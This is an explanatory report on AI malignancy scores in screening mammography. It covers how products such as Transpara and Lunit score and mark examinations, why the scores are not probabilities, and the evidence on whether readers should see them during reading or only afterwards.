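# AI malignancy scores shown to readers in screening mammography

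## How screening mammograms are read and what the software displays

Screening mammography uses X-rays to examine the breasts of women who have no symptoms, to find cancers while they are small. Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years, Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74, and Britain invites women aged 50 to 70 every three years. The people who interpret the images, called readers, are mostly radiologists, but *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) reports that 40% of 1,258 British readers were specially trained radiographers.

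Several companies now sell software that analyses the same images. It uses deep learning (neural networks trained on large collections of past mammograms) to score how suspicious the examination looks and mark the suspicious regions. Some radiologists want this output on the screen during reading as a second check, while others want it hidden until the reader has judged the images, because the score may change what the reader sees. Much of this dispute depends on how screening decisions are made and what the score means.

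### From four images to a decision

A standard examination has four images, showing each breast from above (the craniocaudal view) and from the side at an angle (the mediolateral oblique view). Most organised European programmes use double reading, in which two people read every examination. In Norway, the two readers work independently, and each scores each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of malignancy). If neither reader gives a score above 1, the woman receives a negative result and waits for her next invitation. If either reader gives a score of 2 or higher, the examination goes to a consensus meeting, where two or sometimes three radiologists decide whether to recall her for further tests.

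In *AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening*, Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2021) studied a Swedish hospital group that uses a simpler scale, "normal" or "suspected malignancy". Two radiologists, possibly the same two who first read the images, review every suspected case. The women they recall get more X-ray images, an ultrasound and a needle biopsy.

*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) found a median of 25 seconds per reading in Norway in 2024, and about two minutes per case at the consensus meeting. That year 7.2% of examinations went to consensus, 3.2% ended in recall and 0.63% in a cancer diagnosis, so the meeting dismissed more than half of the cases it discussed. Earlier research cited in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* found that, compared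 with single reading, double reading raises the recall rate if no meeting follows and lowers it if one does. The meeting can dismiss a false alarm from one reader, but it can't catch a cancer that both readers missed, because it doesn't review examinations that both judged normal.

In the United States, a single radiologist typically reads each mammogram. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the practice at Johns Hopkins, where the radiologist can see the software's output, may ignore it, and decides whether to recall the woman, with no formal arbitration. If the display leads the radiologist to a wrong decision, no one corrects it before the woman gets her result.

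American readers also use a different scale and often a different type of image. BI-RADS, the standard radiology scale for mammogram findings, runs from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suggestive of cancer), with a 0 for examinations that need more imaging first. Mathur, McNally and colleagues (2025) explain in *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* that a woman in category 1 or 2 returns to routine screening, while the other categories lead to further work-up. Their hospital screens with tomosynthesis, which builds a scrollable, quasi-three-dimensional stack of images from several low-dose X-rays and takes about twice as long to read as an ordinary mammogram.

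### Counting the outcomes

The table below scales results from 117,709 double-read examinations at two Norwegian centres to 10,000 screened women. The counts come from *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The readers found 737 cancers and recalled 3,071 women who did not have cancer. Another 200 cancers came to light within two years, which the readers had either missed or could not have seen.

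| | Breast cancer | No breast cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 63 | 261 | 324 |
| Not recalled | 17 | 9,659 | 9,676 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

The 17 in the second row are interval cancers: cancers diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one. (Larsen and colleagues also count a cancer that appears 6 to 24 months after a recall that found nothing, so the table simplifies a little by placing all 17 in that row.) The usual measures follow from the table:

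- Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the readers recall: 63 of 80, or 79%.
- Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they leave alone: 9,659 of 9,920, or 97.4%.
- The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found at screening per 1,000 women: 6.3.
- The recall rate is 324 of 10,000, or 3.2%.
- The positive predictive value of a recall is the share of recalled women who have cancer: 63 of 324, or 19%.
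- The interval cancer rate is 1.7 per 1,000.

Sensitivity depends on how long and how thoroughly a programme looks for missed cancers. Readers at Johns Hopkins found 187 of 205 cancers (91%), based on one year of follow-up. The Norwegian follow-up lasted two years, which gave more missed cancers time to be found. Ambinder and colleagues also report that half of the 18 cancers missed at Johns Hopkins were detected on MRI scans of women under high-risk surveillance. A programme without such scans would have counted fewer misses. The cancer detection rate needs no follow-up, so it is available years earlier, but it doesn't measure how many cancers the readers missed.

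These numbers all depend on the recall threshold, which is how suspicious an examination must look before a reader recalls the woman. A lower threshold finds more cancers but produces more false alarms, and programmes set different thresholds. In the screening data from *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, readers recalled 2.33% of women and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, so 27% of recalled women had cancer. This matches the Norwegian detection rate with over a quarter fewer recalls, though differences between the two populations may make screening easier in one of them.

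### What appears on the reader's screen

Two products recur throughout the research: Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, and INSIGHT MMG, from the South Korean company Lunit.

Transpara searches each image for calcifications (small calcium deposits) and for soft-tissue lesions such as masses and distortions. It gives each suspicious area a region score from 1 to 100. According to *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, a proprietary look-up table then converts the highest region score in any of the images into an examination score from 1 to 10, so a single suspicious area can determine the score for the whole examination.

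The look-up table determines what the 1–10 score means. Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019), in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, explain that the calibration uses only normal screening mammograms and places about a tenth of them at each level. Nearly all screening examinations are normal, so about a tenth of all examinations fall at each level. In the Norwegian data, the shares for version 2.1 ranged from 9.0% to 11.1%. The shares for the older version 1.7 were less even, with 5.0% of examinations at level 2 and 12.2% at level 1.

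Newer installations use a continuous scale from 1 to 98 with three bands: low (up to 42), intermediate (43 to 74) and elevated (75 and above). An "elevated" result on this scale is a much stronger signal than an examination score of 10, which Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) also call "elevated" in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. About one examination in ten gets a score of 10, while at Johns Hopkins the elevated band covered 3.1% of examinations in women without earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips (the small metal or gel markers that doctors leave at a biopsy site).

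The Johns Hopkins version marks calcifications on the images with a diamond and soft-tissue findings with a circle. It marks at most two findings per view, and only those in the intermediate or elevated band. The version that Johansson and colleagues saw drew a red circle around the lesion with a percentage beside it, such as 79% in one view and 83% in the other, and put the examination score in the lower right-hand corner. Displays also vary between sites because other companies build the workstation screens and hospitals can configure the output. In the Norwegian project behind *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, examinations with scores of 1 to 7 had no marks.

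Lunit's software gives each breast an abnormality score from 0 to 100 and shows suspicious areas in a coloured heatmap. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) write in *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* that the display shows one or more marks, each with its own region score, for scores of 10 or above, and no marks for scores below 10. Lunit (2026) tells customers that the software does not mark lesions that are visible but not suspicious. A reader therefore cannot tell from an unmarked image whether the software detected nothing or detected something and scored it below 10.

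### Why a score is not a probability

A region score of 83% does not necessarily mean an 83% chance of cancer, though it looks that way. Cancer is more common at higher scores, but the score and the chance of cancer can be very different. Lunit describes the number as the AI's confidence level and warns that it does not measure severity. Some researchers use language that encourages the misreading. *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography*, a reader study with Lunit's software, uses the term "malignancy probability score".

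The 1–10 score is a rank, so a 5 does not mean a 50% chance of cancer. In the Norwegian data, version 2.1 gave a 5 to 13,023 examinations, and 9 of the women examined had a cancer at screening or in the following two years. It gave a 10, the highest score, to 12,605 examinations, of which 778 (6%) involved cancer.

Lunit's scores also can't be read as percentage probabilities of cancer, at least on the test results in the company's clearance summary from the US Food and Drug Administration, FDA (2026). At the default threshold of 10, sensitivity and specificity were both 82%. At those rates, among the 10,000 women in the table, the software would flag 66 of the 80 with cancer and about 1,830 of the 9,920 without it. About 3.5% of the flagged women would have cancer. If the scores were probabilities, that figure would be at least 10%, because every flagged woman would have scored 10 or more.

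ScreenPoint publishes the cancer rates that users should expect in each of Transpara's three bands: 0.25 per 1,000 examinations in the low band, 4 in the intermediate and 167 in the elevated. By the company's own figures, five out of six "elevated" examinations are free of cancer. Ambinder and colleagues compared these rates with what Johns Hopkins radiologists found in women without earlier surgery or clips, which was 0.6, 10.4 and 136 per 1,000. The rates still rose from band to band, but the low and intermediate bands contained more than twice as many cancers as expected, and the elevated band somewhat fewer. Among women with earlier surgery or a clip, the elevated band yielded only about 49 cancers per 1,000, because scars and clips received high scores. An "elevated" result therefore meant roughly a one in twenty chance of cancer for these women, compared with one in seven for the others.

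The chance that a woman with an elevated result has cancer also depends on how common cancer is among the women examined. At Johns Hopkins, 49.4% of women with cancer and 2.7% of women without it fell in the elevated band (again leaving out those with surgery or clips), so an elevated result multiplies the odds of cancer by about 18. In that group, 8.5 women per 1,000 had cancer, so the odds rise from about 1 in 117 to about 1 in 6.4, which is a probability of 13.6%. Reader experiments generally use an enriched test set, which has a far higher proportion of cancers than real screening. If a quarter of the cases are cancers, the same elevated result means an 86% probability of cancer. Trusting an elevated score, which is usually correct in such an experiment, would therefore produce mostly false alarms in a screening clinic.

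A high examination score also does not guarantee that the mark is on the cancer. At Johns Hopkins, the software scored at least 90% of cancers as intermediate or elevated, but it marked the correct location in only 80% to 87% of cancers, depending on the group of women. Of the 18 cancers that readers missed, 10 had an intermediate or elevated score, but in 7 of those 10 the mark was on another part of the breast. Most studies count such a case as a success for the software, even though it would not help a reader who looked at the mark, saw a harmless scar and moved on.

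Scores also change with software updates. When Larsen and colleagues ran two versions of Transpara on the same images, the share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. The share of interval cancers with a score of 10 barely changed (45.0% and 44.5%), because 23 interval cancers rose to a 10 and 24 dropped from it.

### What the threshold trades

A mark appears, or an examination counts as flagged, only when the score reaches a chosen cut-off. Lunit's cut-off of 10 corresponded to about 90% sensitivity in the company's internal tuning data, according to *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*.

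Taib and colleagues tested a lower threshold on a British set of 318 breasts with cancer and 882 without. At a threshold of 10, Lunit's software missed 36 cancers and raised 111 false alarms. At 4.5, which they chose to match the specificity of the average human reader, it missed 25 and raised about 184. The lower threshold therefore caught 11 more cancers and raised 73 more false alarms, a ratio of about seven false alarms to one cancer. But 27% of the breasts in the test set had cancer, a far higher share than in screening. If the same detection and false alarm rates held for the 10,000 women in the table, the lower threshold would catch about 3 more cancers and flag about 820 more healthy women, or close to 300 for each extra cancer. The test cases were deliberately difficult and the study counted breasts rather than women, so the true ratio in screening is uncertain, though it will certainly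 be much worse than seven to one.

For Transpara 2.1.0 on two-dimensional mammograms, the regulator's summary, FDA (2024), reports sensitivity of 97.4% at 70% specificity, 95.2% at 80% and 80.8% at 97%. For the women in the table, moving from the strictest of these settings to the loosest would raise the number of healthy women flagged from about 300 to nearly 3,000, and the number of cancers flagged from 65 to 78. Even 78 is probably too high. In the Norwegian data, the same version gave a score of 8 or more to 32% of examinations, close to the share flagged at the loosest setting, and these included 92% of the cancers when interval cancers are counted. Some interval cancers are not visible on the earlier mammogram, so changing the threshold will not detect them.

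Extra marks can do harm even if they lead to no recalls. In the Johns Hopkins group without surgery or clips, about 45 of every 46 examinations in the intermediate or elevated band were free of cancer, so readers had good reason to dismiss most marks. In three women, however, they dismissed a mark on a real cancer. All three women had an intermediate score, as did a third of healthy women.

### Four uses of the software

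The same output can be used at different points in the reading process, and the point chosen determines whether the reader sees it before deciding.

The software can display its score and marks while the reader examines the images. The FDA cleared Transpara for this use, as a "concurrent reading aid", although the clearance also lets readers consult it before or after their own look at the images.

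Under the FDA clearance for Lunit's product, physicians should view the output after completing their initial read. Another product in the same regulatory class carries the opposite instruction on this disputed point. Reading the mammogram first is meant to limit automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence points against it.

The software can also act as a separate reader, either replacing one of the two humans or joining them as a third. A score above a set threshold then counts as a vote to send the case to the consensus meeting. The human readers need not see the score. Hovda and colleagues calculated that replacing one reader would halve the time Norwegian radiologists spend on screen-reading, from 6.5 to 3.3 person-years across the country. The saving is modest because reading is only 9% of their total work, and a rise in the recall rate from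 3.2% to 5.5% would more than cancel it.

The score can also be used to sort the worklist. Mathur and colleagues recommend that radiologists read elevated-risk examinations first, so that women with cancer wait less. Linköping University Hospital in Sweden assigns two readers to examinations with a score of 8 to 10 and one reader to the rest. The most radical option is for radiologists not to read low-scoring examinations at all. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated this on 2,652 examinations. Skipping scores of 1 to 5 reduced the number of examinations to read by 47% but excluded 7% of the cancers, while skipping only scores of 1 and 2 reduced it by 17% and excluded 1%.

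Clinics can combine these uses, as the Swedish MASAI trial did with sorting and display. Sorting can also reveal part of the score, even with every number and mark switched off, if the radiologist knows that today's pile holds the high-risk examinations. Readers who see the output still make the final decision. The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, by Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, treat the software as an optional aid whose findings a radiologist may overrule without giving a reason in the report.

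## The case for showing the score during reading

Radiologists who want the score on the screen expect it to change readers' decisions, and they want it to. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues said so in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an early report from the Swedish MASAI trial published in 2023. They let readers see the examination score during reading to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI".

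The argument for showing the score during reading is that readers adjust to how common cancer is among the examinations they read. A reader who knows that an examination is from a group with almost no cancer should be less likely to recall the woman, which would reduce false alarms. In the trial, one in 14 examinations with the highest score led to a cancer diagnosis, and a reader who knows this should be more likely to recall the woman and so miss fewer cancers. The AI's marks on the images add a separate benefit by pointing to lesions the reader has overlooked.

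Cancer is harder to spot in ordinary screening because it is rare. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, quotes the researchers Jeremy Wolfe and Karla Evans: "If you don't find it often, you often don't find it." A reader who sees a high score knows that cancer is more likely than usual in that examination.

Computer-aided detection software began marking suspicious areas on mammograms in the 1990s, long before deep learning. Large studies found that it raised recalls and biopsies without finding more cancers, and researchers often blame its many false marks. Newer software did better in early experiments. In one from 2020, described in Ridley's *Concurrent use of AI helps radiologists on mammography*, 14 radiologists read 240 examinations and found 69.1% of cancers with the software and 65.8% without it.

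### The argument as a calculation

Every reader has a recall threshold, even if they have never put a number on it. The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) states that a reader should act when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a programme considers a missed cancer 49 times as bad as a needless recall, it should recall a woman when her odds of cancer exceed 1 to 49, a probability of 2%.

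The 2% figure is illustrative but plausible. In Norway, 19% of recalled women had cancer, but that figure includes women with obvious tumours, so the least suspicious recalls must have had a much lower chance of cancer.

Before looking at the images, the reader can start from the prior odds, which are the odds of cancer in the group the woman belongs to. The images then multiply those odds by a likelihood ratio: how many times more common the finding is in women with cancer than in women without it. The rule for recall is therefore:

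prior odds × likelihood ratio > 1/49

Without a score, the reader starts from the same odds of cancer for every woman (leaving aside age, symptoms and family history). In the Norwegian data, 8 women in 1,000 had cancer, which is odds of 1 to 124. At those odds, a finding 2.5 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it is enough for recall.

With a score, the starting odds of cancer depend on the score's band. ScreenPoint expects 0.25 cancers per 1,000 examinations in Transpara's low band, or odds of 1 to 3,999, so the reader needs a likelihood ratio of 3,999/49, or about 82. The same calculation gives about 5 for the intermediate band and 0.1 for the elevated band.

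Cancer rates from other sources differ but show the same pattern. The table adds rates from Johns Hopkins, the MASAI trial, and MammoScreen (2025), a competing product whose figures are for a typical screening population. The MASAI trial's bands are examination scores of 1–7, 8–9 and 10, and its rates count only cancers found at screening.

| Cancer rates from | Cancers per 1,000 (low, intermediate, high) | Likelihood ratio needed for recall (low, intermediate, high) |
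|---|---|---|
| ScreenPoint, expected | 0.25, 4, 167 | 82, 5.1, 0.10 |
| Johns Hopkins | 0.6, 10.4, 136 | 34, 1.9, 0.13 |
| Lång and colleagues | 0.2, 4.7, 72 | 104, 4.3, 0.26 |
| MammoScreen, expected | 0.7, 10, 111 | 31, 2.0, 0.16 |

A stricter threshold raises all three ratios by the same factor. With ScreenPoint's rates, raising the threshold from 2% to 5% gives ratios of 210, 13 and 0.26. At any threshold, recall from the low band takes about 800 times as much evidence as recall from the elevated band.

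A likelihood ratio below 1 is evidence against cancer. The reader should therefore recall a woman with an elevated examination unless her images look at least ten times as typical of healthy women as of women with cancer. Readers in the MASAI trial had similar instructions, which were to recall the riskiest 1% of examinations except for obvious false alarms.

The reader's judgment can go into the same formula. Norwegian double reading led to recall for 79% of women with cancer and 2.6% of women without it, so a decision to recall has a likelihood ratio of about 30, and a decision not to recall about 0.22. If these ratios hold in every band, a typical woman in the low band whose reading is suspicious has a 0.7% chance of cancer, which is below the threshold for recall. A typical woman in the elevated band whose reading is normal has a 4% chance, which is twice the threshold. Readers who don't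 know the score would wrongly recall the first woman and fail to recall the second.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that someone who combines evidence correctly can't do worse on average with more of it, because they can always give the extra evidence no weight. Anyone who wants to hide the score therefore has to show that real readers combine evidence badly.

### Counting the same evidence twice

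The main objection is that the likelihood ratios do not hold in every band, because the software and the reader look at the same images. For example, the same spiky-edged mass can put an examination in the elevated band and make the reader suspicious. The ratio of 30 comes from all screened women, most of whom have nothing suspicious on their mammograms. In the elevated band, nearly everyone has something suspicious, including the five in six women who don't have cancer, so a suspicious finding there does much less to distinguish women with cancer from those without it.

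The correct likelihood ratio compares women with and without cancer in the same score band. If the reader sees exactly what the software detected, that ratio is 1 and the chance of cancer stays at 17%. Multiplying the odds by 30 would wrongly raise it to 86%.

That mistake wouldn't change the decision, since both figures are far above 2%. Double counting matters more near the threshold. Suppose a reader sees a faint asymmetry in an examination with an intermediate score, and that across all examinations this finding is six times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. The formula gives a 2.4% chance of cancer, so the reader recalls the woman. But if the asymmetry also caused the intermediate score, it may be only twice as common in women with cancer within that score band, and the true chance would be 0.8%. Readers can also double-count reassurance. If dense tissue hides a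 tumour from both the software and the reader, a low score adds little to the reader's impression that the breast is normal.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether radiologists make this mistake. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the software's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The software was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its output didn't improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history, which contains information that isn't in the image, did improve it.

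In the model that best fitted the radiologists' answers, they gave the software too little weight and wrongly treated its prediction as independent of their own reading. The first error only reduces the software's benefit, but the second can make a reader's decisions worse than they would be without it. Diagnoses improved when the software's prediction was confident and got worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, in most cases, either the radiologist or the software should decide alone.

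Reading chest X-rays is a different task from reading mammograms, and the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with five specialists because most chest conditions have no definitive test. But the overlap they describe exists whenever software and a reader assess the same image. If their result carries over to mammography, very low and very high scores should help readers, while intermediate scores may do harm.

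### Twelve radiologists with an eye tracker

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how readers use the display. Twelve Dutch screening radiologists, with 4 to 32 years of experience, read 150 examinations from the national programme, half of them with cancer. They read every examination without AI support and then, at least 52 days later, with Transpara. The risk category appeared as soon as they opened an examination, and they could press a button to see the marks and region scores. For each examination, the radiologists decided whether to recall the woman and rated their suspicion on a slider.

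The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen cancer-free examination. The readers' AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with the software, a statistically significant gain. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant (P = 0.06 and 0.46). The software alone had an AUC of 0.99. In an accompanying editorial, quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Jeremy Wolfe wrote that the readers "could have had more faith in this AI".

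The results by risk category, which Gommers gives in full, come closest to testing the argument from prior risk:

| Highest region score | Examinations with cancer | Sensitivity, without → with software | Examinations without cancer | Specificity, without → with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 0 | – | 47 | 93.8% → 98.2% |
| 40 to 59 | 4 | 46% → 40% | 24 | 86.8% → 85.8% |
| 60 to 79 | 12 | 54.9% → 61.8% | 4 | 46% → 40% |
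| 80 or above | 59 | 89.5% → 95.6% | 0 | – |

Readers became less willing to recall low-scoring examinations and more willing to recall high-scoring ones, as Lång and colleagues had predicted. Results in the two middle categories were mixed, which fits the worry about double counting, though some of those figures rest on only four examinations. The study's greatest weakness is that the software was never badly wrong. In the table, no cancer scored below 40 and no cancer-free examination scored 80 or above. In a follow-up experiment with 48 examinations that the software had scored inaccurately, Gommers and colleagues found that the display made readers less accurate.

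The software also seems to have made the radiologists perform more alike. One found 65% of the cancers without it and 84% with it, but that reader's specificity fell from 99% to 92%. Another had recalled too many women without cancer, and the software raised that reader's specificity from 76% to 95%, while sensitivity fell from 88% to 85%. Across all 12 radiologists, sensitivity ranged from 65% to 91% without the software and from 80% to 93% with it. Twelve readers are too few to be sure of the pattern, but a screening programme might value it because a woman's result would depend less on who reads her mammogram.

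Average reading time hardly changed (29.4 seconds without the software and 30.8 with it), but the radiologists spent 5 seconds less on low-risk examinations and about 10 seconds more on those scoring 60 to 79. Gommers said in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* that low scores probably reassured readers, while high scores prompted a second, more careful look. Most examinations in real screening get low scores, so showing the score might save time there.

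The eye tracker recorded pauses over 9.5% of the breast area when the radiologists used the software, and 11.1% when they didn't. With the software, they looked at the cancers for longer (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4) but didn't reach them any sooner. They searched more of the breast before switching on the marks (7.5%) than afterwards (4.7%). Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and with software this accurate it probably was. But if the software misses a cancer, a reader who looks at less of the breast is less likely to find it.

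The recordings also show why readers missed cancers. Without the software, they missed 165 in 900 readings. In roughly 21 of these the reader never looked at the lesion, in 50 they looked for a second or less, and in 94 they looked for longer but decided against recall. With the software they missed 115, roughly 10, 24 and 81 in the same three groups. The changes in the proportions were not statistically significant. Readers rarely failed to look at a cancer at all, so marks that only direct the eye can prevent just a small share of misses, and most of the possible gain lies in changing how readers judge what they have already seen.

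All 12 radiologists did the unaided session first because the researchers reused readings from an earlier study. Practice or memory may therefore explain part of the improvement. The readers also had no previous mammograms for comparison, which made the task harder than real screening and may have increased the software's benefit.

### What moved recall decisions in a list full of cancers

The argument from prior risk assumes that readers change their threshold when cancer becomes more common. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested this with 758 examinations from the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. Half of the women received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Three radiologists, who didn't know this proportion, followed the Swedish procedure of two readings and a consensus discussion, first without software and then, six weeks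 later, with Lunit's scores and marks. The software also labelled each examination positive or negative, using a cut-off of 40 chosen in earlier research to match the average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without software | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with software | 75% | 86% |
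| Software alone | 69% | 96% |

On the same mammograms, the study radiologists found many more cancers than the original readers but also raised far more false alarms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and lowered their threshold without meaning to. Other differences may have contributed. The original readers were different people, had previous images, knew of any symptoms, and made decisions that had consequences for real women.

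Adding the software moved the radiologists back towards its own, stricter threshold for recall. They recalled 94 fewer women, 71 healthy and 23 with cancer. Whether this was an improvement depends on how common cancer is among the women being read. In this list, about a quarter of the women no longer recalled had cancer, so by the 2% rule the radiologists should still have recalled them. If sensitivity and specificity changed by the same amounts among 10,000 ordinary screened women, about 1,860 healthy women would avoid recall and 5 cancers would go undetected, or one cancer for about every 380 recalls avoided. By the 2% rule, that would be an improvement. But this gain would not occur in real screening, because the original readers had recalled only 6 of the 379 healthy women.

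Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In one, the reader follows wrong suggestions and makes more mistakes overall. In the other, the software shifts the reader's threshold towards its own, so one type of error becomes rarer and the other more common. The researchers think screening programmes could use this shift deliberately, to find more cancers in high-risk groups and avoid false alarms in low-risk ones.

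In this experiment, radiologists across the two reading positions changed 168 readings from positive to negative and only 6 from negative to positive. About a third of the 168 changes were wrong, because the woman had cancer. The software may not have caused all of these changes. The unaided session always came first, and the radiologists might also have called fewer mammograms positive on a second unaided reading.

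Whether readers reversed a positive reading depended most on how suspicious they had been. When they had rated an examination 3 on the five-point scale, they reversed 30% of positive readings in the first position and 48% in the second. At a rating of 5, they reversed one reading in the first position and none in the second. They also reversed about a quarter of positive readings based on a single sign of cancer, but at most 6% of those based on three or more. This matches the calculation, which implies that strong evidence from the images should outweigh a low score.

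Reversal rates also varied with the type of sign. In the first position, radiologists reversed 29% of positive readings that involved architectural distortion (a disturbed tissue pattern without a clear mass) but only 8% of those that involved calcifications. Over both positions, they wrongly reversed about 5% of positive readings with distortion and 6% of those with calcifications. These figures don't support Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' statement that wrong reversals were also more common for subtle signs. Radiologists reversed readings of calcifications less often, but when they did, they were usually dismissing a real cancer.

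## The case for withholding the score until the reader has judged

In the Stockholm experiment, radiologists who could see the software's output reversed dozens of correct positive readings. People who want the score hidden until the reader has judged the images worry most about reversals like these. They accept that the software is usually right, but they object that a reader who sees its score first can no longer give a separate opinion, because the score has already influenced where the reader looked and how suspicious the findings seemed.

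### How a display can cut a search short

Automation bias can begin when the software marks nothing on an examination. The reader knows that unmarked examinations rarely contain cancer, so they scan the breast faster and less completely, and can miss any tumour in the part they skip. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, describe a radiologist in a busy session who quickly signs off an unmarked mammogram and overlooks a small spiky-edged mass that the software also missed.

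Experience does little to correct the habit. At the Johns Hopkins rate of 0.6 cancers per 1,000 low-band examinations, a reader who only glanced at them would be right roughly 1,700 times for every cancer. They would learn of a miss only when the cancer was found, perhaps a year or two later. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, warns that readers can't feel automation bias the way they can feel themselves getting tired.

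A mark in the wrong place can also shorten the search. According to *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, which reports laboratory search experiments, a mark probably makes people search one area first and the others less. In one experiment, participants shown a misplaced mark were also more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass. They had found the mass, so the mark seems to have affected their judgment as well as their search. The same laboratory has seen this effect on judgment in some experiments but not in others.

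*The message matters* calls the overall pattern an "over-reliance effect". Correct marks reduce misses, but when the software leaves a cancer unmarked or marks somewhere else, people miss more cancers than they would without the software. The case for withholding the score depends on that comparison with unaided reading, because there would be little reason to hide the score if wrong output merely failed to help.

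### How a number can pull a judgment

Anchoring can mislead even a reader who has searched the whole breast. Suppose a radiologist would rate a lesion 60 on a 100-point scale of suspicion without seeing the AI score, and recalls women whose lesions rate 50 or more. The display shows a score of 20 for that region. The radiologist starts from that number, adjusts upwards while studying the lesion, and stops too soon. If the final rating is weighted 70% towards the radiologist's own impression and 30% towards the score, it comes to 48, and the woman is not recalled.

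Conti and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the software marks a lesion but gives it a low score. The radiologist had noticed faint spikes at the lesion's edge, but sets that concern aside and reports it as probably benign. A later biopsy finds invasive cancer.

A reader can be right to move towards the score, because it contains information. Anchoring is a mistake when the reader moves further than the score justifies, for example by following it when the image clearly contradicts it. Researchers can best detect this by showing readers output known to be wrong, as an experiment in Cologne did with BI-RADS categories. In a Milan experiment, "anchoring" refers to a related error, revising a correct first reading towards wrong advice. Readers can still make that error when they read the images first.

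### Dismissing advice that is right

Readers can also err by disagreeing with the software with little or no reflection. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) calls this under-reliance, as distinct from over-reliance, which is agreeing just as unreflectively. It links under-reliance to negative attitudes towards AI, a strong sense of professional autonomy, and a lack of information for checking the suggestion. False marks probably contribute too, because readers get used to dismissing them.

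Withholding the score doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse, because a reader who has already recorded "normal" may defend that judgment by looking for reasons why the mark is wrong. Still, a reader who dismisses a correct mark reaches the same result as they would have without the software, whereas one who drops a correct suspicion because of a low score does worse.

### Why two readers need to make different mistakes

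European guidelines call for independent double reading, as Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) note in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*. The second reader is there to find cancers the first missed. If both readers see the same display, they are more likely to miss the same cancers.

Suppose two readers each miss 200 of 1,000 cancers, and their misses are independent. The second reader then misses a fifth of the 200 cancers the first missed, leaving 40 that both miss.

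Now suppose both readers see the output of software that marks 900 of the 1,000 cancers. A correct mark lowers a reader's chance of missing a cancer from 20% to 15%, while the absence of a mark raises it to 50%. Each reader then misses 135 marked cancers and 50 unmarked ones, or 185 in total, down from 200. But the number that both readers miss rises from 40 to about 45, of which about 20 are marked and 25 unmarked.

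| Who sees the display | Cancers missed by each reader, per 1,000 | Cancers missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reader | 200 and 200 | 40 |
| One reader | 185 and 200 | 37 |
| Both readers | 185 and 185 | 45 |

With these numbers, the pair does worse than two unaided readers if each reader misses more than 44% of the unmarked cancers. A single aided reader does worse than an unaided one only above 65%. Between those two figures, an experiment that averages individual readers' results would show a benefit, but a double-reading programme using the same software would find fewer cancers. The result also depends on how much correct marks help. If they lowered the chance of a miss to 10% instead of 15%, the pair would miss only 34 cancers, and showing the display to both readers would help.

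Even without software, readers tend to miss the same cancers, because some are hard for everyone. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) analysed a British trial in which 50 readers judged the same 60 cancers. Without software, the average reader missed 24% of them. If the misses were independent, two readers would both miss about 6%. But all 50 readers recalled the same 18 cancers, so every miss was among the other 42, and two readers chosen at random would both miss at least about 8% of the 60.

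This weakens the argument in one respect, since there is less independence for a shared display to remove. But Povyakalo and colleagues also report that the software's errors correlated with the readers' errors. Such software tends not to mark the cancers that readers find hardest, which are the ones for which a second, independent search is most useful.

A shared display can also make false alarms look more convincing. If both readers flag a case because of the same false mark, those at the consensus meeting may treat the two opinions as separate evidence.

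### Older software in American clinics

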